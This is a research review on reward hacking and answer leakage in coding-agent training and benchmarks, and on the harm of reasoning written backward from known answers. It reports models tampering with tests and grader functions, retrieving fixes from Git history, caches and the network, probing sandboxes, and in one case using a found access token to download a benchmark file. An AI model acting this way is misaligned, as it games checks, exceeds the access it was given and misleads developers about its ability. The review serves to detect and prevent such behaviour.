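Zeng and colleagues add a separation step before the loop. They run the reference solution, see which files it changes, and use this to decide which files and folders to copy into a fresh sandbox for grading. They had GPT-5.6-Luna run the loop on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, then had a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, attack the result. The table shows the share of Opus 5's attempts that succeeded.

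| Type of attempt | Original tasks | After separation | After the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack without hints | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attack with published methods as hints | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attack with the grading code in view | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Honest attempt | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

Separation accounts for most of the drop from 69.9% to 12.1%, but the loop was still needed for some attacks, such as those on a task to repair the Astropy library. Separation copied the whole project folder into the new sandbox, so a model could still submit its own tests in place of the real ones. The fixer limited the copy to one source file. The hacker then disabled the library function that the tests used to compare results, and when the fixer wrote a new comparison function, the hacker overwrote that too. By the end of the loop, all three of Opus 5's attacks on this task failed,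 even though it could see the grading code.

A loop like this can also block honest work. In their KernelBench run, Zhong and colleagues used the reference solution in place of a solver model. The final grading code stopped every attack in their evaluation but also rejected every honest attempt, partly because it had disabled the standard way of loading custom code, which the reference solution did not use. After they relaxed two of the defences, at least 92% of honest attempts passed and the attacks still failed. On Terminal-Bench, where they used a solver model, the share of honest attempts that passed fell from 76.1% to 65.2%.

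Zeng and colleagues lowered the honest pass rate by only about two percentage points, because they also reviewed each repair and reran known good solutions against it. When they removed all the checks on repairs, including the solver, the rate dropped to 71.2%.

### Weak tests in a well-isolated sandbox

When Opus 5 could read the grading code, separation lowered its success rate only from 99.3% to 96.1%. Some attacks can still interfere with the tests from inside the new sandbox, as in the Astropy task, but others succeed without interfering. In the audit that Zeng and colleagues describe, one test searched a file for the text of a required setting, and a model added the text as a comment, which has no effect. Another model had to write a script that diagnoses failing disks, but its script ignored the diagnostic data and relied on names such as "healthy_ssd". Both attempts would pass even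 in a perfectly isolated sandbox, because the tests run as intended but check too little.

Rajan found the same contrast in newer benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench 4.1, a model told to attack the grading system got past a proof checker in one task, but none of its attacks on the test runner or the reward file worked. On Terminal-Bench 2, Rajan found public leaderboard entries that had passed with wrong programs. One program, a random sampler, gave wrong results for skewed distributions but passed because the test used only the standard normal distribution, which is symmetric.

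For some tasks, no test inside the sandbox can reliably check whether the model did what was asked. One Terminal-Bench task asks the model to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover the contents. Zhong and colleagues note that from inside the container the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion, so changing the grading code cannot fix the problem.

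## Reference solutions left within the model's reach

A correct patch can also be a bad training example if the model copied the accepted fix from its container or the internet. Neither the tests nor differential testing can detect this, because a copied patch behaves exactly like the reference solution. Matching the reference doesn't prove copying either, since a fix the model wrote itself for a small bug often matches it.

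A model trained on such a trajectory learns to search for an existing fix. This search fails when a programmer brings the model a new bug, because nobody has fixed it yet.

### A fix stored as a later commit

Most projects keep their history in Git, which stores each version as a snapshot called a commit. To build a task from a real fix, a developer copies the repository and sets the files back to the commit just before the fix. The later commits usually stay in the copy. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found later commits in most of the task collections they used to train small coding models. The project's main branch was typically thousands of commits ahead of the version the model had to repair. The command `git log --all` lists these commits, including the fix, without a network connection.

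In one run, Liu and colleagues trained a model with 9 billion parameters while this history was still in place. The share of attempts that used a Git command to reach past the task's commit rose from about 5% at step 10 to 99% by step 200. These attempts earned 0.30 more reward on average, and the researchers call this the dominant reward hack on those tasks. Some of the commands may have been harmless browsing, but that would not explain such a rise, and the model seems to have learned where the answers were.

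In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a larger model in 147 environments, each of which supplies tasks, tools and a grader. They audited the environments throughout the run and found several versions of the same leak. SWE-Gym and OpenSWE, two sets of repository tasks, included the full repository history. SWE-smith had inserted each bug as an uncommitted change, so `git diff` displayed the bug and another Git command restored the original code. In the MiMo coding environment, 519 of 2,698 tasks still had the finished implementation on the main branch.

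### Pruning the history without breaking the grader

Deleting a branch does not delete its commits. Git keeps them in its object store, the database behind the repository, until a clean-up removes whatever nothing points to any more. Liu and colleagues therefore prune each repository in five steps before the model starts:

1. They detach the working copy from its branch, so that they can delete the branch without losing the task's own commit.
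2. They delete every branch and tag.
3. They remove the stored addresses of remote copies.
4. They clear the reflog, Git's record of where branches used to point, because Git keeps any commit listed there.
5. They run Git's clean-up, which deletes the commits that nothing points to.

The grader still works after this because it takes the reference solution from the dataset's records, not from Git, and the task's commit remains for comparison with the model's edits.

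Any of these steps can fail without stopping the attempt, because the researchers did not want a slow clean-up to end it. Instead, they confirm that no branches, tags or remote addresses remain. In an earlier run, the researchers learned from this check after 240 training steps that the pruning was missing. But the check would not catch a clean-up that failed at the last step and left the fix in the object store.

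Liu and colleagues describe a stricter method used by Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Cursor replaces the whole history with one new commit and restores the original history only for grading. This removes the fix more reliably, but it also removes the older commits, which programmers normally read to learn why the code is the way it is.

SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed the later commits from SWE-bench Verified. Older copies may still be in use, since *Maco-RL* reports that models retrieved fixes from the Git history in SWE-bench Verified. The containers for SWE-bench Pro still held the fixes when Liu and colleagues examined them.

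### Installed copies, hidden tests and feedback

The reference solution can also remain in ordinary files. *Maco-RL* trained a model partly on CodeWorld, a set of tasks that involve implementing whole features. Installing a Python project often leaves extra copies of its code, for example in a build folder, a packaged archive or a package manager's cache. Removing a feature from the source folder does not remove those copies, and the model recovered the target code from them. In one early run, it did this in 12.33% of all CodeWorld trajectories but in 42.84% of those that earned a reward.

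The second figure is so much higher because honest solutions were rare. In an initial screening with eight attempts per task, about 83% of the CodeWorld tasks had no successes. On tasks this hard, even occasional leaks account for a large share of the rewarded attempts, just as false positives do even at a low rate.

The grader itself can give away the answer through the messages it returns. Zarov and colleagues fixed this kind of leak in 60 environments, more than any other kind of reward hack they found. Most of these leaks came through one of three channels:

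- The feedback on a submission contained part of the answer.
- A tool's result reached the model with its metadata still attached, and the metadata included the answer.
- An error message, meant to help the model try again, quoted the reference.

For example, SWE-rebench V2, a set of repository tasks, listed the name and result of each hidden test after every failed submission. A test's name reveals less than a patch, but it may show which function or case the test checks. The 60 environments include leaks of this kind as well as complete answers and grading rubrics, and some aren't coding environments, so the number doesn't show how often a model could read a whole solution. Zarov and colleagues now return only whether the submission was correct, its score and some counts.

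Several environments also stored the hidden tests where the model could open them. These environments now copy the tests into a randomly named folder when the model submits and delete them afterwards.

### From the history to the network

When one of these routes is closed, the model often turns to another. Zarov and colleagues removed the later commits from OpenSWE and then audited 66 sessions. In 24 of them, the model had downloaded the repository or the fix from GitHub, which hosts the original projects. Those 24 sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the rest. In SWE-rebench V2, downloads accounted for 11 of the 19 sessions that earned the full reward.

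Liu and colleagues try to prevent this by cutting off network access for almost everything. They apply the block outside the container, because the model can see and change any setting inside it. They dropped nine of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because those tasks' tests need a website, so even the reference solution fails without a connection.

Many environments need the network to install software. Zarov and colleagues allow access to some addresses during setup and switch to stricter rules before the model's first command. Even a rule that permits only package downloads can let the fix through. Go's public download service supplies any later commit of a project as a package, and does the same for copies of the project under other owners' names. The rules therefore have to block the task's project and all its copies by name.

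### What leaked fixes do to scores

Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories*, measured the effect of the history leak in SWE-bench Pro. They ran each model five times on all 731 tasks in the public containers, with no internet access. They compared these scores with those from containers that had the same files and older commits but no later commits.

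| Model | Score with later commits | Score without them | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder Next | 57.75% | 43.39% | 14.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.45% | 50.58% | 6.87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.67% | 50.01% | 3.66 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.90% | 56.58% | 3.32 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.47% | 55.90% | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.00% | 54.50% | −0.50 |

Most of the other models changed by about a point or less, within the normal variation between runs. The leak therefore also changed the ranking, since Opus 4.6 scored higher than GPT-5.2 with the later commits present and more than five points lower without them. Qwen3-Coder Next's developers had published a score of 44.3%, close to its score without the later commits.

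A drop in the score does not measure how many trajectories contain a leaked fix, because a model may look up a fix it could have written itself. On 5.33% of tasks, GPT-5.4 displayed the exact commit with the fix and then passed, but its score fell by only 3.32 points.

Liu and colleagues found a larger gap in a small test on SWE-bench Pro. With the Git history and network open, a 27-billion-parameter model passed 39 of 60 attempts, and an audit found that it had used a leak in 19 of the 39. In 17 of those 19, the model identified the fix from the Git history, and in seven it fetched code over the network, so in some it did both. If it had needed the leak in all 19, it would have passed only about 20 attempts with both routes closed, but it passed 30. The comparison is rough because there were so few attempts, but it suggests that the model could have solved about half of those tasks without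 the leak.

Those unnecessary lookups hardly change a benchmark score, but in training each one is a trajectory that teaches the model to look up the answer. Liu and colleagues point out that a developer can correct an inflated score by closing the leak and rerunning the benchmark, but has to retrain a model that has learned to retrieve fixes.

### Searching where there is nothing to find

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested whether models look for the fix even when it isn't there. Gui removed the later commits, cleaned the object store and blocked the network. Nine models then tried 20 tasks from three large projects: the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. Each model tried each task three times. The models could read files and propose a fix but could not change anything.

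Gui sorted the attempts to find the answer into three levels of severity:

- At the lowest level, the model looks for commits later than the task's own, or tries to download the fix.
- At the next level, it searches Git's object store for commits that no branch or tag points to.
- At the highest level, it searches the rest of the disk for a newer copy of the source code or the hidden tests, or probes the limits of the sandbox.

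Nearly every model made such attempts, mostly on the hard tasks. No model made any on two simple tasks, correcting an email address in a copyright notice and adding a file-type label. On the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks, MiniMax M3.1 Flash searched for the answer on nine, while Kimi K2.7 used a suspicious command on only one, which was also the only task where Claude Opus 4.8 used any of the listed commands. That task involved a broken build configuration, and every model queried the installed packages, which Gui accepts was probably ordinary work.

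Gui concludes that the searching is a shortcut the models learned in training environments that leaked the answer. The main objection is that reading a project's history is ordinary engineering. A programmer repairing an old version of a program would sensibly check whether a newer version already contains the fix, and may not think of this as cheating.

An experiment by Gupta and colleagues shows how hard it is to judge intent from a command. They told four Qwen models to read each file's history before editing it and to search the whole history for every name mentioned in the issue, which is advice a careful programmer might give a junior colleague. In the public SWE-bench Pro containers, these instructions raised the score of Qwen3.6 27B from 51.40% to 66.81%, and the researchers attribute about 23 points of the higher score to leaked fixes. Qwen3.5 27B had gained nothing from the later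 commits without the instructions, but its score rose by about eight points with them.

Gui partly allows for this objection. The study does not count `git log --all` as cheating, and it gives searches for later commits the lowest severity because developers sometimes carry newer fixes back to old versions. But it does count commands that a programmer working on C code might need, such as listing the installed header files. The read-only setup may also have encouraged searching, since a model that was stuck could not try a change and run the tests. The number of attempts is therefore probably too high as a measure of cheating.

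Some of the other attempts are hard to explain as ordinary engineering. On one kernel task, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that it was in "a benchmark setup" and that the fix might have been left in the repository. It searched for commits that no branch pointed to, tried to reach the kernel's website, and looked through the disk for another copy of the source. A programmer would have no reason to expect a deleted commit to contain the solution, but a model might if it had often found solutions there.

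This still does not show that leaky training caused the behaviour, because Gui did not train any models. In Liu and colleagues' run, Git searches rose from 5% to 99% of attempts, so leaky training can produce the habit quickly, but they did not test whether that model kept searching after the leak was closed. They also found that an untrained 9-billion-parameter model exploited open containers much less than the 27-billion-parameter one, and suggest that stronger reasoning helps a model discover shortcuts. But ability cannot be the whole explanation, because Opus 4.8 is a strong model and hardly searched. Gui's explanation is plausible for the more elaborate searches but weaker for routine checks of the history.

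For a developer choosing training data, the model's intent matters less than whether the fix appeared in the trajectory. Once it has, a pass no longer shows that the model could have worked out the fix itself. Searching the disk can also do harm. Gui notes that on a programmer's own computer, the same search would reach private files, other projects and passwords.

### Reading the trajectories as a second filter

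Tests check only the final code, so a developer who wants to remove copied solutions has to examine how the model arrived at it. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models, describes such an audit of the family's largest model on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The model had passed 500 of 712 attempts. A judge model read each full trajectory along with the task, the reference solution and the test results, and decided whether the agent had solved the task itself. It flagged 24 of the 500 passes (4.8%), which lowered the pass rate from 70.2% to 66.9%.

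In two of the 24 cases, the agent had manipulated the tests. The other 22 were leaks:

| How the agent got the answer | Flagged passes |
|---|---|
| Read the expected answer in the task's setup scripts | 8 |
| Copied the fix from the original project's public repository | 5 |
| Used an answer contained in the files supplied with the task, such as the Git history | 5 |
| Downloaded the benchmark's own solution and tests | 4 |

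One flagged attempt is less clear-cut than plain copying. The task was to recover records from a damaged database, and the agent accidentally deleted the log file that held them. It then found a GitHub access token in the container, located the task in the benchmark's public repository and downloaded an encrypted copy of the log. It decrypted the file and recovered all 11 records. The agent did recover the records itself, but only by using a file and a key it should not have had.

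These figures come from an evaluation, so they do not measure how common leaks were in the model's training data. The report also gives no error rate for the judge. Still, all 24 cases came from 10 of the 89 tasks, so a developer could remove most of the problem by repairing or dropping a few tasks.

Zarov and colleagues used their audits to find and close leaks while training continued. Every one to three days, they searched between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions for warning signs, such as Git commands that reached past the task's commit, downloads from code-hosting sites, and feedback that resembled a reference solution. They also rebuilt the submitted work from the three highest-scoring sessions in each environment and examined what it did. They checked every finding against the original logs before acting on it. The model was better at finding leaks than they were, and they first discovered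 many types of leak through its attempts rather than by reviewing the environments' code.

A search for known commands catches only the routes that someone has thought of. Gupta and colleagues counted a leak only when a model displayed the exact commit with the fix, and they describe the result as a lower bound. A model can also see the fix in a list of changes, in a comparison between branches, or in a later commit that builds on it. Opus 4.6 displayed the exact commit on 4.67% of tasks, but its score fell by 6.87 points when the later commits were removed. A judge that reads the whole trajectory can notice these other routes, though it may mistake legitimate use of older commits for a leak.

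Telling models what they may not use can be simpler than detecting violations. Gui cites earlier audits in which models kept searching after the network was blocked, but searched less when the prompt named the forbidden sources. Ghosh similarly found that models stopped opening a forbidden file once the instructions spelled out the rule.

Neither audits nor sandboxes can deal with a fix that the model remembers from pre-training. Popular projects are public, so the training data may include both the bug and its fix. In one of Gui's FFmpeg tasks, GLM-5.3 Flash wrote that it recalled a fix in the official version and then tried to download the code. The attempted download made the memory visible, but a model that just writes down the fix it remembers leaves a short, tidy trajectory that looks like quick understanding.

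Gui counts such recall as honest work because the model already had the knowledge when the task began. That is reasonable when judging conduct, but training on a remembered fix has much the same weakness as training on a copied one, since it rewards the model for knowing this particular repair.

Zarov and colleagues saw signs of the same problem outside coding. In an environment built on past cricket matches, the model won 61.8% of its bets, compared with the 57.5% expected if the market odds were accurate. The model may have remembered some of the results. For an insurance simulator, they altered the historical storms so that the model could not recognise the year. A real bug in a well-known project is harder to disguise, because the model can recognise the project from the code it has to repair.

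## Reasoning written backwards from a known solution

A test-based filter yields no training examples for tasks that the model never solves, which may be the tasks it most needs to learn. To get examples for these tasks, developers sometimes give the correct answer to the generator, the model that writes the training data, and ask for reasoning that reaches it. They then remove the answer from the prompt and keep the reasoning, so the example looks as if the generator had solved the problem unaided.

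### A recipe for problems the model cannot solve

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, introduced this recipe and called it rationalization. They trained GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, in repeated rounds:

1. The model attempts every training question and writes out its reasoning before its answer.
2. For each question it gets wrong, it tries again with the correct answer marked in the prompt.
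3. A filter keeps every attempt from either step that ends in the correct answer.
4. The researchers fine-tune the original model on these examples, without the marked answers, and use the result in the next round.

Without the second step, rationalisation, training stalls once the model stops solving new questions. Adding it raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA, which has multiple-choice questions about everyday life, from 68.8% to 72.5%, close to the 73.0% of a model 30 times larger. Accuracy on GSM8K, which has school maths problems, rose only from 10.1% to 10.7%, but rationalisation had supplied examples for just 0.5% of the training problems there.

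Zelikman and colleagues argued that a model given the answer can work backwards, which is easier than finding the answer. They also tried sampling more varied attempts instead, but this produced worse models because more of the attempts reached the right answer through bad reasoning. Their results show that a rationalised example can be better than no example, but they did not compare it with reasoning written for the same question without the answer.

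The recipe can go wrong if hints remain in the training data. In some experiments they left hints in part of it, and the model learned that the hinted answer was always right. When asked where Billy might have waited for his wife to arrive from France, the model reasoned that people wait for flights at airports, but then chose the hinted answer, "train station".

*SkillFactory* (2025) still uses this recipe. When a question is too hard for the generator, the prompt includes the correct answer as a hint, with an instruction never to mention it. The prompt also suggests writing "this does not feel right... maybe I should try again" and then reasoning towards the hinted answer. A filter removes every response that contains the word "hint", but the hint still influences the remaining responses, since the generator switches answers at the right point only because it was given the correct one.

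### Why the filter misses the problem

A rationalised example is sampled from P(reasoning | question, answer), but a model in use has only the question, so it samples from P(reasoning | question). *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a mismatch between training and use. A correctness filter can't detect the mismatch, because the generator has the answer in its prompt and can always end with it. A correct ending is therefore little evidence that the reasoning could have led to the answer from the question alone.

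The rationalised leap-year example gives a model no reason to think of century years. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *One Student, Many Teachers*, expect the problem to be worst when the generator is given only a short final answer, because it has to invent all the steps.

Keeping only correct attempts also selects by the answer, but its effect is much milder. Suppose the generator works without the answer and the filter keeps the correct attempts. A piece of reasoning that reaches the right answer then appears among the kept examples with frequency

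P(reasoning | question) / P(correct answer | question),

and reasoning that reaches a wrong answer has frequency zero. The denominator is the same for every attempt at a question, so the filter deletes the failures and leaves the relative frequencies of the successes unchanged. Everything that remains is reasoning the generator can produce from the question alone. Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, show that this is the right distribution to learn from if the aim is to make correct answers more likely.

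By Bayes' rule, this distribution is also P(reasoning | question, answer). But a model with the answer in its prompt writes whatever it has learned to write after such a prompt, which may be very different from a sample from this distribution. Phan and colleagues saw an extreme case when they trained a generator that was given the answers. It wrote almost the same reasoning as it would have without the answer, including the mistakes, and then pasted in the correct answer. The difference between the two distributions was about 0.61 nats (a unit of information) for the reasoning and 42.5 nats for the final answer.

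### An experiment that changed only the prompt

A controlled experiment from July 2026 measured how training on rationalised examples affects a model. Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, wrote reasoning for maths problems under two prompts. The blind prompt, used for answer-blind generation, only asked it to solve the problem. The leaked prompt added the correct answer and asked for reasoning that reaches it.

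The generator made two attempts at each problem under each prompt, and a filter kept the first correct one. The researchers selected the 935 problems with a correct attempt under both prompts, so that the two training sets contained the same questions. They fine-tuned a copy of Qwen3-8B on each set with the same settings, then tested both copies on other problems without showing them any answers. The penalty is accuracy after blind training minus accuracy after leaked training.

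| Test | After blind training | After leaked training | Penalty in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school maths | 95.4% | 90.5% | 4.9 |
| Minerva, university-level problems | 48.7% | 38.5% | 10.2 |
| MATH-500, a mix of competition problems | 95.1% | 78.9% | 16.2 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025, harder competition problems | 71.7% | 44.4% | 27.2 |

All figures are averages over three training runs. AIME has only 60 problems, but the penalty there was between 26 and 29 points in every run. Before any fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B scored 95.2% on MATH-500, so leaked training took away ability the model already had.

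The leaked examples were about 5,800 characters shorter on average, which could have taught the model to think too briefly. To test this, the researchers trained a model on blind examples shortened to match. It scored 95.0%, so length does not explain the penalty.

Part of the penalty comes from unfinished answers. In one run, the leaked-trained model failed to produce complete reasoning and a readable answer on 42 of the 500 MATH-500 problems, compared with four for the blind-trained model. On problems that both models finished, the gap was still 7 to 10 points.

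### The penalty on code that passed its tests

The researchers repeated the experiment on MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks. For code, the leaked answer was the reference solution, and the filter kept only attempts whose programs passed all of a task's tests. This gave 379 tasks with a passing attempt under both prompts.

| Test | After blind training | After leaked training | Penalty in points |
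|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 68.3% | 58.8% | 9.5 |
| HumanEval+ | 72.8% | 63.6% | 9.2 |

Every program in both training sets had passed its tests, so a test-based filter would accept both equally. But in the first fifth of the reasoning, 13.0% of the leaked examples repeated a fragment of the reference solution word for word, compared with 1.3% of the blind ones. Over the full reasoning, the figures were 92.1% and 12.2%. Some overlap is natural, since short programs for the same task often share a line.

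The evidence is weaker for code than for maths. The MBPP+ penalty ranged from 5.3 to 11.9 points over three runs, and the HumanEval+ penalty is only 1.6 standard errors from zero, so it could plausibly be due to chance. The paper's limitations list the code experiment among those without a length control, but an appendix reports one. In it, a model trained on shortened blind examples scored 70.7% on MBPP+, compared with 70.8% for full-length blind examples and 59.2% for leaked ones. If the appendix is right, length explains almost none of the penalty, but the control covers only two of the three runs, the two with the largest penalties.

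MBPP tasks are also far smaller than repository tasks, where reasoning alternates with commands and their results. The experiment therefore does not show how large the penalty would be for coding agents trained with hints or by teachers that can see the solution.

### Stating the answer before deriving it

To look for a visible difference between the blind and leaked maths examples, the researchers defined the answer-first rate as the share of examples that state the correct answer within the first 20% of the reasoning. It was about 47% for the leaked examples and 26% for the blind ones. In 42% of the leaked examples, the answer appeared within the first 5% of the reasoning, compared with 13% of the blind ones. A blind example can also give the answer early if the problem is easy or if the generator guesses well and then checks the guess.

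To test whether these early statements caused the harm, the researchers split the 935 leaked examples into those that stated the answer early and those that didn't, and trained a model on each group. Because the early group might contain easier problems, they also trained models on the blind examples for the same two groups of problems. The table gives MATH-500 accuracy from one run.

| Group of problems | Trained on blind examples | Trained on leaked examples |
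|---|---|---|
| Leaked example states the answer early (438) | 94.0% | 64.2% |
| Leaked example states it later or never (497) | 94.8% | 86.2% |

The leaked examples lowered scores by 29.8 points in the early group and 8.6 in the other. Averaged over three runs, the early group lost 16.9 points more. The blind results hardly differ between the two groups, so the choice of problems did not cause this gap.

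The researchers then deleted the line in each early example that first stated the answer, which removed about 1.4% of the text. A model trained on the shortened examples scored 88.8% instead of 64.2%, which recovered 83% of the loss.

That is a surprisingly large effect for one line. If the generator had reasoned backwards throughout, deleting the opening answer should have helped much less. Most of the remaining text seems to have been usable, and the main damage probably came from teaching the model to announce an answer before working it out. A model that hasn't been given the answer can do this only by guessing and then defending the guess.

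The trained models' solutions fit this explanation. On MATH-500, the leaked-trained model gave its final answer early in 48.7% of its solutions, compared with 36.5% for the blind-trained model. It did so more often when it was wrong (74.2%) than when it was right (44.7%). The gap between the two models depends partly on length, since the leaked-trained model writes longer solutions. When early answers are counted over a fixed number of characters, the gap shrinks to two to four percentage points on problems that both models solved.

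The early statement cannot be the whole cause, because leaked examples without an early statement still lowered performance by 8.6 points. The researchers also tried neutral prompts, which showed the answer but did not ask for reasoning towards it. They attribute the harm mainly to asking for such reasoning rather than to showing the answer.

### Predicting the penalty from unused examples

A developer can measure the answer-first rate before training anything. The researchers compared how much it rose when the generator could see the answer with the penalty that followed on MATH-500. They used eight models, each trained on its own examples:

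| Model | Rise in answer-first rate (points) | Before training | After blind training | After leaked training | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.6 | 96.0% | 94.0% | 64.8% | 29.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 26.2 | 92.6% | 89.6% | 59.8% | 29.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.8 | 95.2% | 95.1% | 78.9% | 16.2 |
| Nemotron-8B | 17.9 | 95.4% | 92.2% | 74.6% | 17.6 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 11.1 | 94.4% | 94.8% | 82.6% | 12.2 |
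| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 11.0 | 79.6% | 89.7% | 82.4% | 7.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 9.3 | 88.2% | 92.2% | 83.4% | 8.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −0.2 | 77.8% | 65.8% | 64.6% | 1.2 |

The correlation is 0.96. For four of the models, the researchers fixed their predictions before testing the trained versions: penalties of 24.4, 17.4, 10.1 and 7.5 points. They observed 29.8, 17.6, 12.2 and 8.8. The predictions ranked the models correctly but were all too low.

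The relation was measured on only eight models, five of them versions of Qwen. The researchers excluded a ninth, Phi-4-reasoning, which had the largest rise in the answer-first rate (45.5 points). Its accuracy fell below 5% after either kind of training, so it could not show whether the relation holds for a rise that large. The answer-first rate therefore looks useful for warning a developer about a generator, but less useful for calculating the exact loss in accuracy.

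Leaked training raised the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's score from 79.6% to 82.4%. A developer who didn't know that blind training would have raised it to 89.7% could take this for a success and miss the problem. But answer-blind examples are not always good training data, since blind training lowered the Llama-based DeepSeek model's score by 12 points.

The damage also occurs when one model generates the examples and another learns from them. The penalty was 14.8 points when Qwen3-8B learned from Nemotron's examples and 10.2 points when it learned from GLM's. When the smaller Qwen3-1.7B learned from Qwen3-8B's examples, the penalty averaged 6.9 points, but this result is much less certain because the three runs gave 16.8, 4.0 and −0.2.

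### No penalty on multiple-choice questions

The leaked-trained and blind-trained versions of Qwen3-8B did about equally well on two multiple-choice tests. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the leaked-trained model scored 54.0% and the blind-trained model 54.8%. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, they scored 40.2% and 37.6%, a difference within the normal variation between runs. The researchers attribute the similar results to the fact that choosing an option takes little step-by-step derivation. This may be why rationalisation looked good in STaR, where the clearest gain on questions in ordinary language was on a multiple-choice test.

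The explanation is less convincing for GPQA-Diamond, where many questions need several steps of reasoning. Before training, Qwen3-8B scored 41.9% on it in this experiment, while Peng and colleagues measured 58.1% for the same model. The experiment may have tested the model in a way that did not bring out its full reasoning, so damage to that reasoning would hardly show. Peng and colleagues saw the model's score fall to 49.5% after training on reasoning written with the answer in view, but they had no blind-trained model to compare it with, so the drop could have other causes.

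### Repairing the examples

The table compares Qwen3-8B's MATH-500 scores under each remedy. With the derive-first instruction, the generator is given the answer but told to solve the problem from scratch and reveal the answer only at the end.

| Training examples | MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer-blind | 95.1% |
| Answer shown, with a derive-first instruction | about 90% |
| Answer shown, early-answer examples dropped | 85.1% |
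| Answer shown, no remedy | 78.9% |

Answer-blind generation avoids the penalty by definition. The derive-first instruction removes about two thirds of the penalty and keeps every example. Dropping the answer-first examples removes less of it and discards almost half the data, but a developer can do it without generating new examples.

Peng and colleagues had much less success with a very similar instruction. They studied chat questions with long answers written by a strong model, and told the generator to reason step by step without revealing the answer until the end. They measured how strongly the reasoning depended on the answer in two ways. Lexical anchoring is the share of the answer's distinctive words that appear in the reasoning. Trajectory anchoring is how much the visible answer reduces the generator's uncertainty about each next token:

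average over tokens of [entropy without the answer − entropy with the answer].

On a scale set by reference examples, the instruction lowered lexical anchoring slightly, from 41.9 to 40.2, but raised trajectory anchoring from 47.5 to 52.5. The generator mentioned the answer a little less but depended on it more. Peng and colleagues compare this to a person who is told not to think of a white bear. The comparison is a guess about the cause, since the measurements do not show that the model keeps checking for the forbidden answer.

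After training on examples of this kind, Qwen3-8B's score on AIME 2025 fell from 70.0% to 35.0%. Without the instruction it fell to 33.3%, so the instruction clearly did not help much. Neither drop cleanly measures the harm from rationalisation, because the training data contained no maths of comparable difficulty.

The two findings probably differ because the problems differ. The generator had also solved all 935 maths problems without seeing the answer, so it could derive the answer when told to, but nobody can derive the exact wording of a long chat reply. The choice of maths problems also limits the case for derive-first instructions. Developers mostly want to show the answer when the generator can't solve the problem, and the experiment did not test the instruction on such problems.

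Peng and colleagues address this problem by having the generator first outline abstract steps, such as planning, inference and checking, without specific results, and then write the full reasoning from the outline. This raised the AIME score from 33.3% to 40.0%, or to 44.2% with a generator fine-tuned to write such outlines.

On ArenaHard, a test of open-ended chat questions, the outline method did better than answer-blind generation. Training on the best of three answer-blind attempts scored 46.7, and training on ordinary answer-visible reasoning scored 44.0. The outline method scored 48.2, or 55.1 with the fine-tuned generator. Answer-blind generation is therefore not best for every kind of data, though its advantage in the maths experiment is large.

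### Problems that no blind attempt solves

A developer could limit the damage by showing the answer only for problems that the generator failed, as STaR did. The 2026 experiment also tested this approach, comparing training on blind examples for the solved problems alone with training on those examples plus rationalised ones for the failed problems.

| Model | Rationalised share of the combined set | Blind examples alone | Blind and rationalised examples |
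|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 45.8% | 95.2% | 91.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 27.6% | 92.2% | 90.7% |

Both models did worse when trained on the rationalised examples than when trained with no examples for those problems. Qwen3-8B lost 4.0 points, less than the 7 or so expected if the loss were proportional to the share of rationalised examples. The researchers suggest that the new problems taught the model something useful and so offset part of the harm. Both models were already strong on MATH-500 and had little to gain from extra problems. GPT-J had far more to learn, which may be another reason why STaR found a benefit.

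Leaving out the failed problems also has a cost. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *HEAL*, found that a 32-billion-parameter model produced no correct solution in 64 attempts on about 13% of hard competition problems. Training on blind successes alone never shows the student those problems. For some of these problems, they show the generator the answer from the start. For the hardest ones, they help it only partway through:

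1. The generator attempts the problem without the answer.
2. In the first third of a failed attempt, the method finds the step where the generator's uncertainty rises most.
3. It keeps the reasoning up to just before that step, adds a hint there, and lets the generator continue.
4. A second filter looks for steps that are surprising given the text so far but leave the generator very confident of the answer. Such a step suggests that the generator jumped to the known result. The filter drops the fifth of the examples with the most suspicious steps.

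Zhang and colleagues report better results with their method than with rejection sampling, and one of their comparisons gave both methods the same number of attempts. This does not necessarily contradict the 4-point loss, because the two experiments filtered their examples differently. Zhang and colleagues screened all their answer-aided examples for suspicious steps, including those written with the answer in view from the start, while the other experiment filtered its rationalised examples only for correctness.

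Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *RAVR*, make the strongest theoretical case for showing the answer. They define the quality of a piece of reasoning as the probability that the model gives the correct answer after it. If μ is the average quality without the answer in view, they prove that conditioning on the answer raises the average to

μ + (variance of the quality) / μ.

The gain relative to μ is largest when good reasoning exists but is rare, as on hard problems. But the proof relies on Bayes' rule, so it applies to the exact conditional distribution, not to what a model writes when its prompt contains the answer.

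Lin and colleagues also tested the prompt by giving the small model Qwen3-1.7B the answers to 50 questions that it had failed in all eight attempts. For more than half of the questions, a judge model accepted the new reasoning as coherent and free of signs that Qwen knew the answer. This shows that Qwen could explain those answers, but not that it could have found the explanations from the questions alone.

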